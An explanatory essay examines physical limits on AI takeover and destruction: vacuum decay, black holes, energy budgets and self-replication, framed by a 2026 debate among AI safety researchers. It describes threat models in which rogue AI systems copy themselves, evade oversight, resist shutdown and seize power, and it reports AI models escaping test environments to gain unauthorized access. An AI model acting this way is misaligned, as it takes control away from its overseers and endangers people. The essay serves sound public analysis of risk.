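# Could a superintelligent AI destroy the universe, or humanity, at the push of a button? Physical limits and what they mean for takeover risk

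## What would it mean for an AI to "push a button" and destroy everything?

A superintelligence would be an artificial intelligence (AI) much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some AI researchers fear that such a system, if it pursued goals that people did not intend, could kill everyone or take lasting control of human affairs. Some doubters accept that a machine could become that intelligent but ask how it would physically do these things. The economist Robin Hanson expressed this doubt in 2023 when he said that AI wouldn't be able "to push a button and destroy the universe". His employer, George Mason University (2023), quoted the remark in a one-sentence notice.

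The dispute reached a mass audience after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and posted the reasons on X. Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), publicly agreed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" could come in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic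 insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes these statements as alarming but "impossible to validate or appraise".

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (The Next Web, 2026) stresses that Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate. Nobody can measure the frequency of an event that has never happened. The figure also concerns future systems. NDTV reported that Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low and worries about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems.

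Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* sorts experts' worries into two scenarios: people turn very powerful AI into a weapon, or they lose control of it. In the first, AI helps someone make biological or chemical weapons. In the second, a rogue system copies itself, evades oversight, resists shutdown, and then cripples infrastructure or gathers power. Both scenarios leave out most of the steps that would lead to these outcomes.

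Another journalist, Forlini (2026), complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon's post was vague and lacked specific examples. Forlini wanted screenshots, emails, and cases in which company leaders had seen a warning sign and ignored it. Such documents could show that a company behaved recklessly, but they could hardly show how a computer system would physically kill eight billion people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) made a similar distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, writing that Coxon can testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but that some of the other claims lie outside Coxon's expertise. The physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh raised the physical question most bluntly. *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) argues that extinction scenarios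 tend to include tens of thousands of words on the computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on how the killing would happen.

The science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) that the real counter-argument concerns how the whole debate is framed, not the probabilities. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, drawing on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and a myth of singular genius, while journalists have assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. Pinker (2026) took a milder position in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, writing that the dangers are real but "doomerism" may be counterproductive.

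Scott Alexander, the blogger to whom Pinker's letter is addressed, has answered a cruder charge related to Ball's, that the companies issue warnings to raise their share prices or win regulation that suits them. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Coxon left two months before his company shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This evidence counts against the profit motive but less against Ball's charge, since academics can pick up an industry's framing as easily as journalists can. The speakers' motives and standing are in any case a poor guide to what is physically possible, and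 anyone persuaded by Ball has all the more reason to ask about the mechanism itself.

### Capability and power

Some of the confusion starts with the word "superintelligence". Kaveh uses it for a machine that is better than the best human at just about everything. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further and defines it as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". The institute expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. "Military capacities" could mean skill at planning campaigns, which is a mental ability, or the ability to win a war, which also requires an army. On the second reading, a superintelligence has an army by definition, which assumes much of what the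 sceptic wants to dispute.

A system's capability is what it can work out or do when someone gives it the means, while its power is what it can bring about with the means it has.

The best strategist who ever lived, locked in a room with a telephone, could work out how to win a war. But whether anything happened outside the room would depend on who answered, whether they believed the strategist, and what resources they had. The strategist would command an army if a general answered and obeyed, but would have no power if the line were dead, despite being just as brilliant. With a working line, the strategist would persuade, hire, bluff and borrow, and each success would make the next call easier. Capability can be turned into power in this way, but how fast and how far depends on the people and resources it can reach.

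An AI would exert power through its connections to computers and to people. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, which is a small case of capability becoming power. Coxon warns of both when he writes that future systems will "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". Hacking and discovery are capabilities, but the systems would still have to acquire power and resources, and the argument about whether an AI could "push a button" is largely about how they would do that.

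Kaveh thinks that writers on AI risk often miss the gap because they have chess in mind. A chess player can be sure of losing to a much stronger opponent without knowing which moves will beat them. But in chess, both sides start with equal forces and moves take effect immediately, so an opponent needs little more than better thinking to win. Kaveh argues that the physical world has friction and material bottlenecks that no amount of thinking removes. How much friction there is in any given case remains an open question, and a superintelligence might find routes with less of it than people expect.

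Not everyone finds the concept of superintelligence useful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to think of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, whose effects may still be transformative. They think utopian and dystopian forecasts both make the mistake of treating AI as something like a separate species. For the physical question, it still makes sense to assume a superintelligence, because any limit that would bind it would also bind anything weaker.

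### What counts as a button

Hanson's phrase is a figure of speech, but it can be made exact. A button, in the sense that matters here, is a means of destruction that meets four conditions:

- it is already in place;
- it works at once;
- it needs no one else's help;
- nobody can stop it after it starts.

Each condition removes a chance for other people to interfere. If the means is already in place, there is no construction for anyone to discover. If it works at once, nobody has time to respond. If it needs no help, nobody can refuse to give it. If nobody can stop it, discovering it late makes no difference. Whether something counts as a button also depends on who is pushing it, since a device that is a button for its owner may be far out of reach for an AI in a data centre.

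A nuclear launch order is the nearest thing to a button that people have built. It more or less meets three of the conditions, since the weapons are in place, an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, and nobody can call it back. It fails the condition about help. A US president can order a launch without anyone's consent, but officers have to carry out the order, and any of them might refuse. An AI would first have to gain control of the weapons or deceive the people who control them.

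Starting an engineered epidemic takes several steps. Someone has to design the pathogen, obtain materials, grow it and release it. An AI without robots or a laboratory would need people to do this, and they may or may not know the purpose of the work. The disease then needs weeks or months to spread. Once released, it spreads even through people who have no wish to help, and although isolation, vaccines and treatment can slow or end it, no one can simply switch it off. An epidemic is therefore not a button, but it could start with few people noticing and still become very hard to stop.

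A slow economic takeover meets none of the conditions at the outset. Hanson described one version in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). AIs might gradually come to hold more wealth than humans because they are more patient, more productive or better protected from theft. They might also collect agency rents, the benefits an agent can keep for itself when the owner cannot see exactly what it is doing. People could remain comfortable and yet "no longer be at the center of running our civilization". This process depends on the cooperation of owners and customers, who could withdraw it at any time in the early years. It is much less clear whether they could still do so once AIs ran most of the economy, so the process might meet the last condition decades later.

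The cases show that how suddenly a means of destruction works is separate from how much harm it does, although the image of a button conflates the two. For example, an ordinary light switch roughly meets all four conditions but destroys nothing.

### The universe, human life and human control

The debate also involves three different outcomes. Hanson's remark was about the destruction of the universe, while Hubinger's estimate was about human extinction. Other fears are about takeover, in which one or more AIs gain control over human affairs and people cannot reverse it.

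Public estimates often combine the last two. P(doom) is someone's best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, but Axios noted that "doom" means literal extinction to some people, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of control over society. The figures in that article run from 10%, the low end of the ranges given by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of the spread may come from people answering different questions. The survey that Alexander cites also combined the outcomes, asking about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who answered 10% might have put extinction at 9%, or at 0.1%, with disempowerment making up the rest. Because the split is unknown, readers can't directly compare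 that answer with Hubinger's figure, which is about the death of all humans.

Destroying the universe would kill everyone, and killing everyone would leave nobody in control of anything. But proof that an AI could not destroy the universe would not tell us whether it could kill everyone on one planet, and proof that it could not kill everyone would not tell us whether it could rule them. An AI could take over without causing extinction, since people might live on under an AI that they could not remove. Extinction could also happen without a lasting takeover. A small group might use a weapon designed by an AI to kill everyone, themselves included, with no AI in charge at any stage. Or a rogue AI might kill everyone and then fail when the power stations stopped.

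Each outcome also requires different evidence. Whether anything could destroy the universe is a question for fundamental physics, mostly the theory of vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light. Whether anything could kill all humans depends on biology, geography and how many survivors an attacker would have to find. The research organisation RAND has studied this question, and *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a short account for general readers by RAND researcher Vermeer, reports that a little arithmetic suggests it wouldn't be easy. Whether humans keep control depends on who commands armies, owns companies and runs power grids, and on whether those people could take back what they had handed over, and vacuum physics provides no evidence about either.

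### The sceptical argument

With the terms in place, the doubt that Hanson's phrase expresses can be set out as an argument:

1. A superintelligent AI would have no button.
2. Without a button, its attack would take time and would need human help.
3. People could then notice the attack and stop it.
4. So AI takeover is a less serious risk than the warnings suggest.

No single sceptic has made the argument in quite this form, and support for it comes from several sources. Hanson gives general reasons to think there would be no button. He argues in the Quillette essay that most innovation has been incremental, and that even in periods of rapid change, such as the industrial revolution, single breakthroughs have only rarely changed everything at once. If that pattern holds, each of the best AIs will have competitors of similar ability, so no AI is likely to have a decisive weapon years before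 everyone else.

Kaveh offers the best support for the claim about time and help, using as the main example *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In its darker ending, a superintelligent system kills all humans in 2030, once they get in the way of its plan to cover the land with factories and solar panels. Kaveh objects that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilization takes a long time, whoever does the planning. On this view, such scenarios take the experience of hacking a computer, where one clever step can open everything at once, and wrongly apply it to mines, ships and supply chains.

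Kaveh and Hanson both raise the problem of detection. Kaveh thinks the logistics of a synchronized worldwide attack, with nobody caught during the preparations, are impossible. Hanson writes that companies usually monitor and test their AIs in great detail, because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage. They especially test unusual situations, where an AI might behave oddly or deceive. An AI that wanted to seize property by force would also need a coalition strong enough to win. Such coalitions are hard to organise, and their members have to fear that the next one will form against them.

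The conclusion is comparative, and neither writer claims that the risk is zero. Hanson allows that a coalition of AIs and their human allies could one day seize most assets and leave most people dead, and he notes that such violent seizures have happened before without AI. Kaveh's conclusion is narrower than the fourth step of the argument, because it concerns only extinction, within this decade and the foreseeable future. He says explicitly that he is not arguing against understanding AI better before developing it much further.

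## Could any technology destroy the universe?

Vacuum decay is the only process known to physicists that might prove Hanson's remark wrong. It would start at a single point and destroy everything it reached. *(Don't fear) the strangelet* (djbinder, 2026) examines several other doomsday ideas from physics, including tiny black holes, the ignition of the atmosphere, and strangelets, which are hypothetical lumps of quark matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. The essay concludes that there are no super-weapons between the nuclear bomb and vacuum decay in destructive power.

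Even vacuum decay would not destroy the whole universe. Because space is expanding, the damage would never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. But it would still reach every place that anyone setting out from Earth could ever visit.

### Why empty space might be unstable

In modern physics, fields fill all of space, and particles are small disturbances in them. A photon, for example, is a disturbance in the electromagnetic field. The vacuum is the state in which there are no disturbances and every field has its default value. Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) compares these defaults to the settings on a control board. The Higgs field is unusual because its default is above zero, and that value determines the masses of electrons, quarks and many other particles. If it were much higher, those particles would become so heavy that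 atoms would collapse.

A field settles where its energy is low. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares this to a boulder settling in a valley. The bottom of the valley is a local minimum, meaning that it is lower than the ground around it, but it is not necessarily the global minimum, the lowest point anywhere. If our vacuum sits in one valley and a deeper one lies beyond a ridge, our vacuum is metastable. Small pushes would leave it where it is, but a large enough push would send it over the ridge. Quantum mechanics also allows a field to pass through the ridge without enough energy to climb it, which physicists call tunnelling.

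Whether the Higgs field has a deeper valley depends on its energy at very high field values. That energy is roughly λh⁴/4, where h is the strength of the field and λ measures how strongly the field acts on itself. The mass of the Higgs boson, about 125 GeV (a proton's is about 1 GeV), fixes λ at everyday energies. But λ changes slowly with energy, and the top quark, the heaviest known particle, makes it fall as energy rises. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), a review of recent measurements, λ drops below zero near 10¹⁰ GeV. The energy curve then turns down towards a deeper valley.

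The review puts the limit for absolute vacuum stability at a top-quark mass of 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV, while the combined direct measurements from ATLAS and CMS, two detectors at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, give 172.52 ± 0.33 GeV. A difference of less than 1% in this mass therefore determines whether the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, predicts a stable vacuum.

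How confident we can be that the vacuum is not stable depends on which measurement of the top quark's mass we use. *Global analysis of a minimally extended scotogenic model* (2026) reports that one value would have to be wrong by 1.9 standard deviations for the vacuum to be stable, and a more precise value by 5.1. The more precise value comes from matching collision data to computer simulations, and physicists are unsure exactly how it relates to the mass in the stability calculation, so 5.1 probably overstates the evidence against stability. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) concludes that present measurements cannot rule out stability.

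All of this assumes that the Standard Model holds at energies nearly a million times higher than those of LHC collisions. Undiscovered particles could remove the deeper valley. For example, in the simplest supersymmetric extension of the theory, other known forces fix the Higgs field's self-interaction, and this instability never arises. New physics could also make decay more likely by opening routes to it that the Standard Model lacks.

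### How large a bubble has to be

Vacuum decay would begin with a small bubble of the new vacuum. *Destroying the universe*, a 2026 essay on whether anyone could trigger the process, compares this to opening a fizzy drink. The carbon dioxide would have less energy as a gas, but it first has to form bubbles, and the surface of a bubble costs energy. In a simple model, the energy of a vacuum bubble of radius R is

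E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

where σ is the surface tension of the wall (its energy per unit area) and ε is the energy that each unit of volume releases when it changes to the new vacuum. The first term is the cost of the wall and the second is the gain from the interior.

The cost grows with the square of the radius and the gain with its cube, so the cost dominates in small bubbles and the gain in large ones. To find the turning point, take the slope of E with respect to R, which is 8πRσ − 4πR²ε, and set it to zero. This gives the critical radius:

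R = 2σ/ε

Below this radius, growing takes energy and shrinking releases it, so the bubble collapses. Above it, growing releases energy, so the bubble keeps expanding. Putting the critical radius into the formula gives the height of the barrier, 16πσ³/(3ε²), which is the energy someone would have to supply to get a bubble past that radius. A bubble that tunnels out of empty space receives no outside energy, so its total energy must be zero. It therefore appears at R = 3σ/ε, where the energy required and the energy released cancel, and is already large enough to grow.

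The formula assumes that the wall is thin compared with the bubble. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, points out that this fails for the Higgs field, because the deeper valley may lie far below ours and the bubble then has no sharp edge. Whether the bubble grows still depends on a similar balance, with the energy stored in the slope of the field taking the place of surface tension. Strumia solved the equations numerically and found that the critical bubble would be about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ metres in radius, billions of times smaller than a proton.

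Once the bubble passes the critical size, the energy it releases accelerates its wall to nearly the speed of light. Any light from the approaching wall would arrive barely ahead of it, so there would be almost no warning. The physicists Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia calculated in 1980 that the bubble's interior would probably collapse under its own gravity, so life would be unlikely to thrive there.

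### How long the vacuum should last if nobody interferes

Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz (2017), in *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model*, calculated how often such bubbles should form by tunnelling. Their best estimate for the lifetime of the universe is 10¹⁶¹ years, and they are 95% confident that it exceeds 10⁶⁵ years. The universe is about 10¹⁰ years old. The lifetime is roughly the time it should take for one bubble to form in a region that many light-years across. They also calculated a chance of about 10⁻⁶⁰⁶ that a bubble should have formed by now close enough to have reached us.

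These exponents are very sensitive to the inputs. Shifting the top-quark mass by its measurement error changes the calculated rate by hundreds of powers of ten. *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability* (Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues, 2024) corrected one part of the calculation. This raised the calculated decay rate by a factor of about a million, but the expected wait is still far longer than the age of the universe. Andreassen and colleagues caution that their estimate of the lifetime is at best an upper limit, since unknown physics at very high energies could shorten it. Still, nothing in known physics suggests that the vacuum will decay by itself on any timescale that matters to people, so a technology would have to start it.

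### The energy is small but the arrangement is not

Strumia calculates that if the top of the ridge lies at 10¹⁰ GeV, the critical bubble contains about 500 joules, roughly the energy needed to lift a 50-kilogram sack by one metre. The most energetic cosmic ray ever detected, known as the Oh-My-God particle, carried about a tenth of that.

The difficulty is getting the energy into the right form. It has to be in the Higgs field, in a region far smaller than a proton, as a smooth wave of at least 1,000 Higgs bosons moving in step, which physicists call a coherent state. An ordinary explosion releases far more energy, but spreads it among countless atoms moving in random directions. The proposals for triggering decay are different ways of trying to get the energy into this form.

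Two colliding particles with enough energy could in principle supply all 500 joules, but that energy is exponentially unlikely to turn into a bubble. Two particles are a very different quantum state from a smooth wave of a thousand bosons, and the chance that one turns into the other falls exponentially with the number of bosons in the wave. More collision energy helps with the tunnelling, but the energy first has to turn into a bubble. In the thin-wall model, higher energies weaken this suppression but never remove it. Strumia argues that for the real Higgs field, they hardly weaken it at all.

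Some physicists have suggested a loophole called Higgsplosion. The number of ways for a collision to produce N Higgs bosons grows extremely fast with N, and the simplest calculations suggest that collisions might easily produce about as many as vacuum decay requires. But those calculations become unreliable at around that number. In more complete calculations, which Strumia reviews, production remains exponentially rare.

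One could instead collide many particles at once to make a tiny, extremely hot fireball. This would supply plenty of energy, but it would produce every kind of particle, not just Higgs bosons. Most of these particles get their mass from the Higgs field, so raising the field would make them heavier and take more energy. In effect, the hot matter raises the ridge and holds the field in place. Strumia concludes that decay stays exponentially slow at any temperature. A dense lump of cold matter would also stabilise the field, according to *Destroying the universe*, and even the core of a neutron star is far less dense than it would need to be to shift the Higgs field by the required amount.

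The remaining option is to build the wave directly. Strumia simulated a spherical shell of Higgs bosons converging on a point. Below a certain strength, the wave formed a bubble that dissolved, and slightly above it, the bubble grew without limit. About 1,000 bosons were enough if each had an energy near 10¹⁰ GeV, while about 2,600 would be enough at a hundredth of that energy. Such a wave would therefore cause vacuum decay without relying on chance.

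Strumia describes the ideas for making the wave as wild speculation. The scheme is to surround a point with colliders, each of which merges a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) and an antimuon into a single fast-moving Higgs boson. The beams would need about 10⁹ GeV per particle, more than 100,000 times the energy of the LHC's beams. *Destroying the universe* estimates that a straight accelerator using existing methods would have to be about 25 times the distance from the Earth to the Moon, or nearly 10 million kilometres, which would fit inside the Earth's orbit. But each Higgs boson would travel only 0.37 micrometres before it decayed, so more than a thousand of these machines would have to make their bosons within that distance of the same point at the same instant.

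Quantum mechanics makes the task harder still, because even with beams focused as tightly as the uncertainty principle allows, only about one muon–antimuon encounter in 100 million would produce a Higgs boson. The failed encounters would fill the target with debris carrying around 100 million times the energy of the wave, and such debris tends to stabilise the vacuum.

Even successful encounters would not produce the wave, because each would make a boson at one place, heading in one direction. The wave requires every boson to be spread over the whole shell and moving inwards everywhere at once. To produce this without the debris, each pair of muons would have to arrive already spread over the shell and linked so that both particles were always found in the same patch. *Destroying the universe* calls preparing even one such pair "completely fantastical". No known law forbids it, but nobody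 has described a way to do it.

### Tiny black holes

A black hole might act as the imperfection where a bubble forms, like a scratch inside a bottle of fizzy drink. Black holes give off Hawking radiation, and smaller ones are hotter. In 2015 the physicists Philipp Burda, Ruth Gregory and Ian Moss argued that very small black holes could make the Higgs vacuum decay quickly. Earlier work by Gregory, Moss and Benjamin Withers had put the upper mass limit for this kind of effect at about a billion Planck masses, on the order of ten kilograms.

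The dispute is partly about the temperature around the black hole. Some calculations assume that the black hole is surrounded by radiation at its own temperature. A real black hole radiates into cold space, so the field a short distance away is much cooler. Andrey Shkerin and Sergey Sibiryakov took this into account and found that decay remained exponentially suppressed, and Strumia agrees.

*Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay* (Geller and Telem, 2026) offers a physical explanation for why black holes would rarely trigger vacuum decay. In its simplified models, a small, hot black hole can emit a fast-moving bubble wall with apparently enough energy to carry the bubble past its critical size, but the wall quickly radiates away too much of that energy to get there. A larger black hole lets the wall keep more of its energy but is colder, and the chance of emitting a wall of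 energy E at temperature T is proportional to e^(−E/T), which becomes tiny as T falls. Decay is fastest for black holes of intermediate size, where it is much faster than in empty space but still exponentially rare.

Two other recent calculations reach similar conclusions. *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse* (2025) also finds that the effect is weak and peaks at an intermediate mass. *False vacuum decay around black holes* (2026) concludes that black holes are probably not enough to trigger decay in the Higgs field or other fields of this type, because Hawking radiation thins out with distance. By contrast, *Vacuum Decay and Baryogenesis Associated with Primordial Black Holes at Finite Temperature* (2026) suggests that black holes about as large as the bubble may greatly reduce the suppression of decay. The evidence now favours the sceptics, although several of these results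 come from simplified models and a full calculation for the real Higgs field could still change that.

Even if black holes did work, someone would have to make one. The simplest way would be to collide two particles at the Planck energy, about 10¹⁹ GeV, at which gravity between particles becomes strong. According to *Destroying the universe*, an accelerator built with existing methods would be somewhat shorter than the radius of the Milky Way, and a particle would take more than 10,000 years to travel down it. Stronger electric fields would shorten the machine, but above the Schwinger limit, empty space produces pairs of particles and the field breaks down. An accelerator working at that limit would be about 10 million kilometres long, though nobody knows how to produce a field close to that strength.

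The particles would also nearly always miss, because at this energy the target is only about 10⁻⁷⁰ square metres. With beams as intense as those planned for near-future colliders, the wait for one hit would be far longer than the age of the universe. It is also unclear whether a hit would produce a suitable black hole, because nobody has a tested theory of gravity at this scale.

### What cosmic rays rule out

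Particles have been colliding in nature for billions of years. When the Oh-My-God particle or one like it strikes a proton at rest, the energy available in the collision is about 50 times that of the LHC. Such collisions have happened many times in the Earth's history without destroying the planet. Robert Jaffe and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in a safety review in 2000, before a new collider opened at Brookhaven in New York. The argument is strong because it requires no theory of what might go wrong. It rules out danger from the LHC and from at least the next few generations of colliders.

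In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees looked at rarer events, in which two cosmic rays hit each other head-on. They estimated that the most violent such collision in our observable past reached about 10¹¹ GeV, comparable to the energy at which the Higgs field may become unstable. Strumia thinks they greatly undercounted these collisions, because cosmic rays probably come from compact objects such as magnetars (highly magnetised neutron stars), where collisions would be far more frequent than in open space. The true number could be up to 10⁵⁹ times higher than the number calculated for evenly spread cosmic rays.

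Even so, these collisions are very unlikely to have triggered decay. Strumia puts the total number of collisions at these energies below about 10⁶⁹, while the chance of any one of them triggering decay would be around 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. The theory predicts that the universe would survive them even if the Higgs vacuum is metastable, so its survival is little evidence of whether the vacuum is metastable.

The evidence from cosmic rays also doesn't cover the engineered wave. Three cosmic rays may occasionally have met at a point, but a thousand never have at such energies. Collisions at the Planck energy are also untested. The evidence therefore covers the machines that people might build in the coming decades, but not the devices that would be most likely to destroy the universe.

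### What physicists think

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) surveyed experts for *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*. They identified 105 researchers with suitable expertise and received 20 replies. Half of the respondents were professors, and 85% had published on vacuum decay.

The first question was how likely it is that our vacuum is metastable. The mean answer was 45.6%, but the answers fell into three groups. Seven people answered between 70% and 95%, mostly because the Standard Model predicts metastability. Another seven answered 10% or less, and many of them doubted that the Standard Model holds at such high energies. The remaining six answered 50%, often to indicate that nobody can know. Most of those who explained their answers agreed on what the Standard Model predicts, so the disagreement was largely about how far to trust it.

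The second question assumed a metastable vacuum and asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay, on purpose or by accident. Eleven of the 20 answered 0%, five answered between 90% and 100%, one said 10% and one said 50%. The published mean of 18.8% is inconsistent with these counts, because five answers of at least 90% would alone bring the average of 20 replies to at least 22.5%. The split is more informative than the mean anyway, since hardly anyone gave an answer close to the mean.

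Four of those who answered 0% argued that if decay could be triggered, it would have happened already, either in the heat of the early universe or in some natural event since. This is a good argument against fireballs and simple collisions as triggers, but a much weaker one against a coherent wave, which nature has no known way of producing. The early universe is also a poor test, because heat stabilises the Higgs field. Three others said the energy scale is too high or that quantum field theory does not allow decay to be triggered, and two said an experiment could only act locally. The last objection seems to fail, because a local bubble that passes the critical size would spread by itself.

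The five at the other end reasoned that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics permit, and some suggested artificial black holes or particle accelerators as large as the Sun. Their argument includes no way to overcome the obstacles Strumia describes, some of which come from quantum mechanics.

The sample is small and may be skewed. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared that journalists would turn the results into a scare about colliders, and Stone and colleagues suspect that the same worry led some respondents to give lower numbers. One respondent wrote that the survey recalled claims that CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Stone, Wright and Saleh's *Vacuum Decay*, a blog post about the survey, adds that Chinese scientists could not open the online form. It also reports that the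 mean answer to the second question was higher, at 36.3%, among respondents who had published on vacuum decay and rated their knowledge highly. With so few people, two or three replies could account for the difference.

### An estimate of 25%

*Destroying the universe* estimates a chance of about 25% that a civilisation with the resources of a galaxy could trigger vacuum decay on purpose.

Part of this estimate comes from the Higgs field. The essay gives a 90% chance that the true particle masses imply a metastable vacuum and an 80% chance that no new physics changes that result, so the chance that the vacuum is metastable in this way is roughly 70%. If it is, the essay gives a 10% chance that someone could build the coherent wave. It adds 6% for small black holes, from a 20% chance that they trigger decay and a 30% chance that anyone could make them. The total is 70% × (10% + 6%), or about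 11%, which the essay rounds to 10%.

The rest comes from quantum gravity, the missing theory that would combine gravity with quantum mechanics. String theory, the best-known candidate, predicts an enormous number of possible vacua, nearly all metastable. The essay gives an 80% chance that ours is metastable for a reason of this kind, apart from the Higgs field, and a 20% chance that a civilisation could exploit it, which makes 16% overall. If this route and the Higgs route are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 25%.

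More than half of the total therefore comes from the route that physicists understand least. Nobody knows what triggering a quantum-gravity decay would involve, and the essay presents its 20% as a guess. The 10% for the coherent wave looks high given the essay's view that the required state appears basically impossible to engineer, although it is reasonable to allow for methods that nobody has thought of. The dispute over black holes matters less than its share of the literature suggests, because ruling them out completely would lower the total by only about three percentage points.

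The survey's means give a lower figure of about 9% (45.6% times 18.8%), though a product of averages is only a rough guide when people disagree this much. Both figures describe what might be possible for an extremely advanced civilisation, not how likely anyone is to do it. According to the essay, success is very unlikely with the resources of the Earth or the solar system.

Vacuum decay clearly fails the first of the four conditions for a button, because no device to trigger it exists or could exist for a very long time. Once started, it would meet the last condition better than any other weapon. Strumia speculates, though, that intense particle beams could in principle hold back a bubble by pressing on it from all sides. The beams would have to be in place from the start, since nobody could catch up with the bubble's wall later.

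### Would an AI want to do this?

An AI that triggered vacuum decay would destroy itself along with everything else, which would defeat most goals it could have. A standard example in AI safety is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that cares only about making as many paperclips as possible. It might kill people for the iron in their bodies, but it would have strong reason to prevent vacuum decay, which would destroy every paperclip and make it impossible to produce more. An AI that wanted to gain knowledge, expand or keep running would have strong reason to prevent it too.

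The exceptions are goals that an empty universe would satisfy. An AI whose only aim was to minimise suffering might prefer a universe with no minds in it. Stone, Wright and Saleh list ending suffering on an astronomical scale among the possible motives for deliberate decay. *the big slurp could eat the boltzmann brains* discusses the stranger aim of getting rid of Boltzmann brains, conscious minds that random fluctuations might assemble in a universe that lasted for ever. A badly specified goal could have a similar result. If an AI cared only about minimising the number of errors or accidents, an empty universe would meet its goal perfectly.

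Someone might also want the ability to trigger decay without wanting to use it. Stone, Wright and Saleh mention defence and threats as possible reasons, and compare the idea to Project Sundial, the physicist Edward Teller's plan for an enormous nuclear bomb. A threat to destroy everything could be useful even to an AI that wanted to keep existing, but only if others believed the threat. An AI confined to the Earth would have trouble convincing anyone who knew the physics.

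An accident would need no motive, and a civilisation might run a risky experiment because some of its members thought the danger acceptable. The coherent wave is unlikely to arise by accident, because someone would have to prepare it so exactly. An experiment at the Planck energy would be a more plausible cause, if tiny black holes turn out to be dangerous after all.

An AI that wanted to destroy the universe would probably need machinery on the scale of a galaxy. This would take a very long time to build, since even light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. Long before the machinery was ready, the AI would have to take control of the Earth, or at least make sure that nobody there could interfere.

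## How quickly could anything wipe out life on Earth?

An AI confined to Earth could use only the energy available there, which rules out some of the most dramatic kinds of destruction for a long time. The table compares the energy needed for destruction with the total energy people use in a year.

| | Energy (joules) | Years of present human energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use in one year | 6 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
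| Energy released by burning every living thing | 10²³ | about 170 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth in one year | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | about 9,000 |
| Heating the oceans to boiling point | 5 × 10²⁶ | more than 800,000 |
| Pulling the Earth apart | 2.5 × 10³² | about 400 billion |

Pulling the Earth apart means lifting every piece away against the gravity of the rest. For a ball of uniform density with mass M and radius R, this takes 3GM²/5R joules, where G is the gravitational constant. For the Earth, the formula gives 2.2 × 10³² joules, but the planet's dense core raises the true figure to about 2.5 × 10³². The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules per second, so its entire output would supply that much energy in about a week.

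The figures for living things, sunlight and the oceans use data from *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). The oceans contain 1.36 × 10²¹ kilograms of water, most of it close to 4 °C, and each kilogram takes 4,200 joules to warm by one degree. Turning the water into steam once it reached boiling point would take more than five times the energy needed to heat it to that point.

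An AI that wanted to boil the oceans or break up the planet would therefore need an industry far larger than today's. Even all the sunlight that falls on the Earth would take about a century to heat the oceans to the boiling point, even if no heat escaped into space. These energy requirements rule out destroying the planet quickly, but they don't rule out a quick end to humanity, because killing people takes far less energy. All eight billion people together weigh perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, about a ten-thousandth of the mass of living things, and a disease gets its energy from the body it infects.

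### Machines that copy themselves

Industry can also grow, and twenty doublings would multiply today's industry by about a million, enough to heat the oceans to boiling within a year. An economy that doubled every year would take two decades to grow that much, but a machine that copied itself every 20 minutes would do so in under seven hours. Self-replication seems to escape the limits of energy and time because the machines build the industry as they go, from whatever lies around them.

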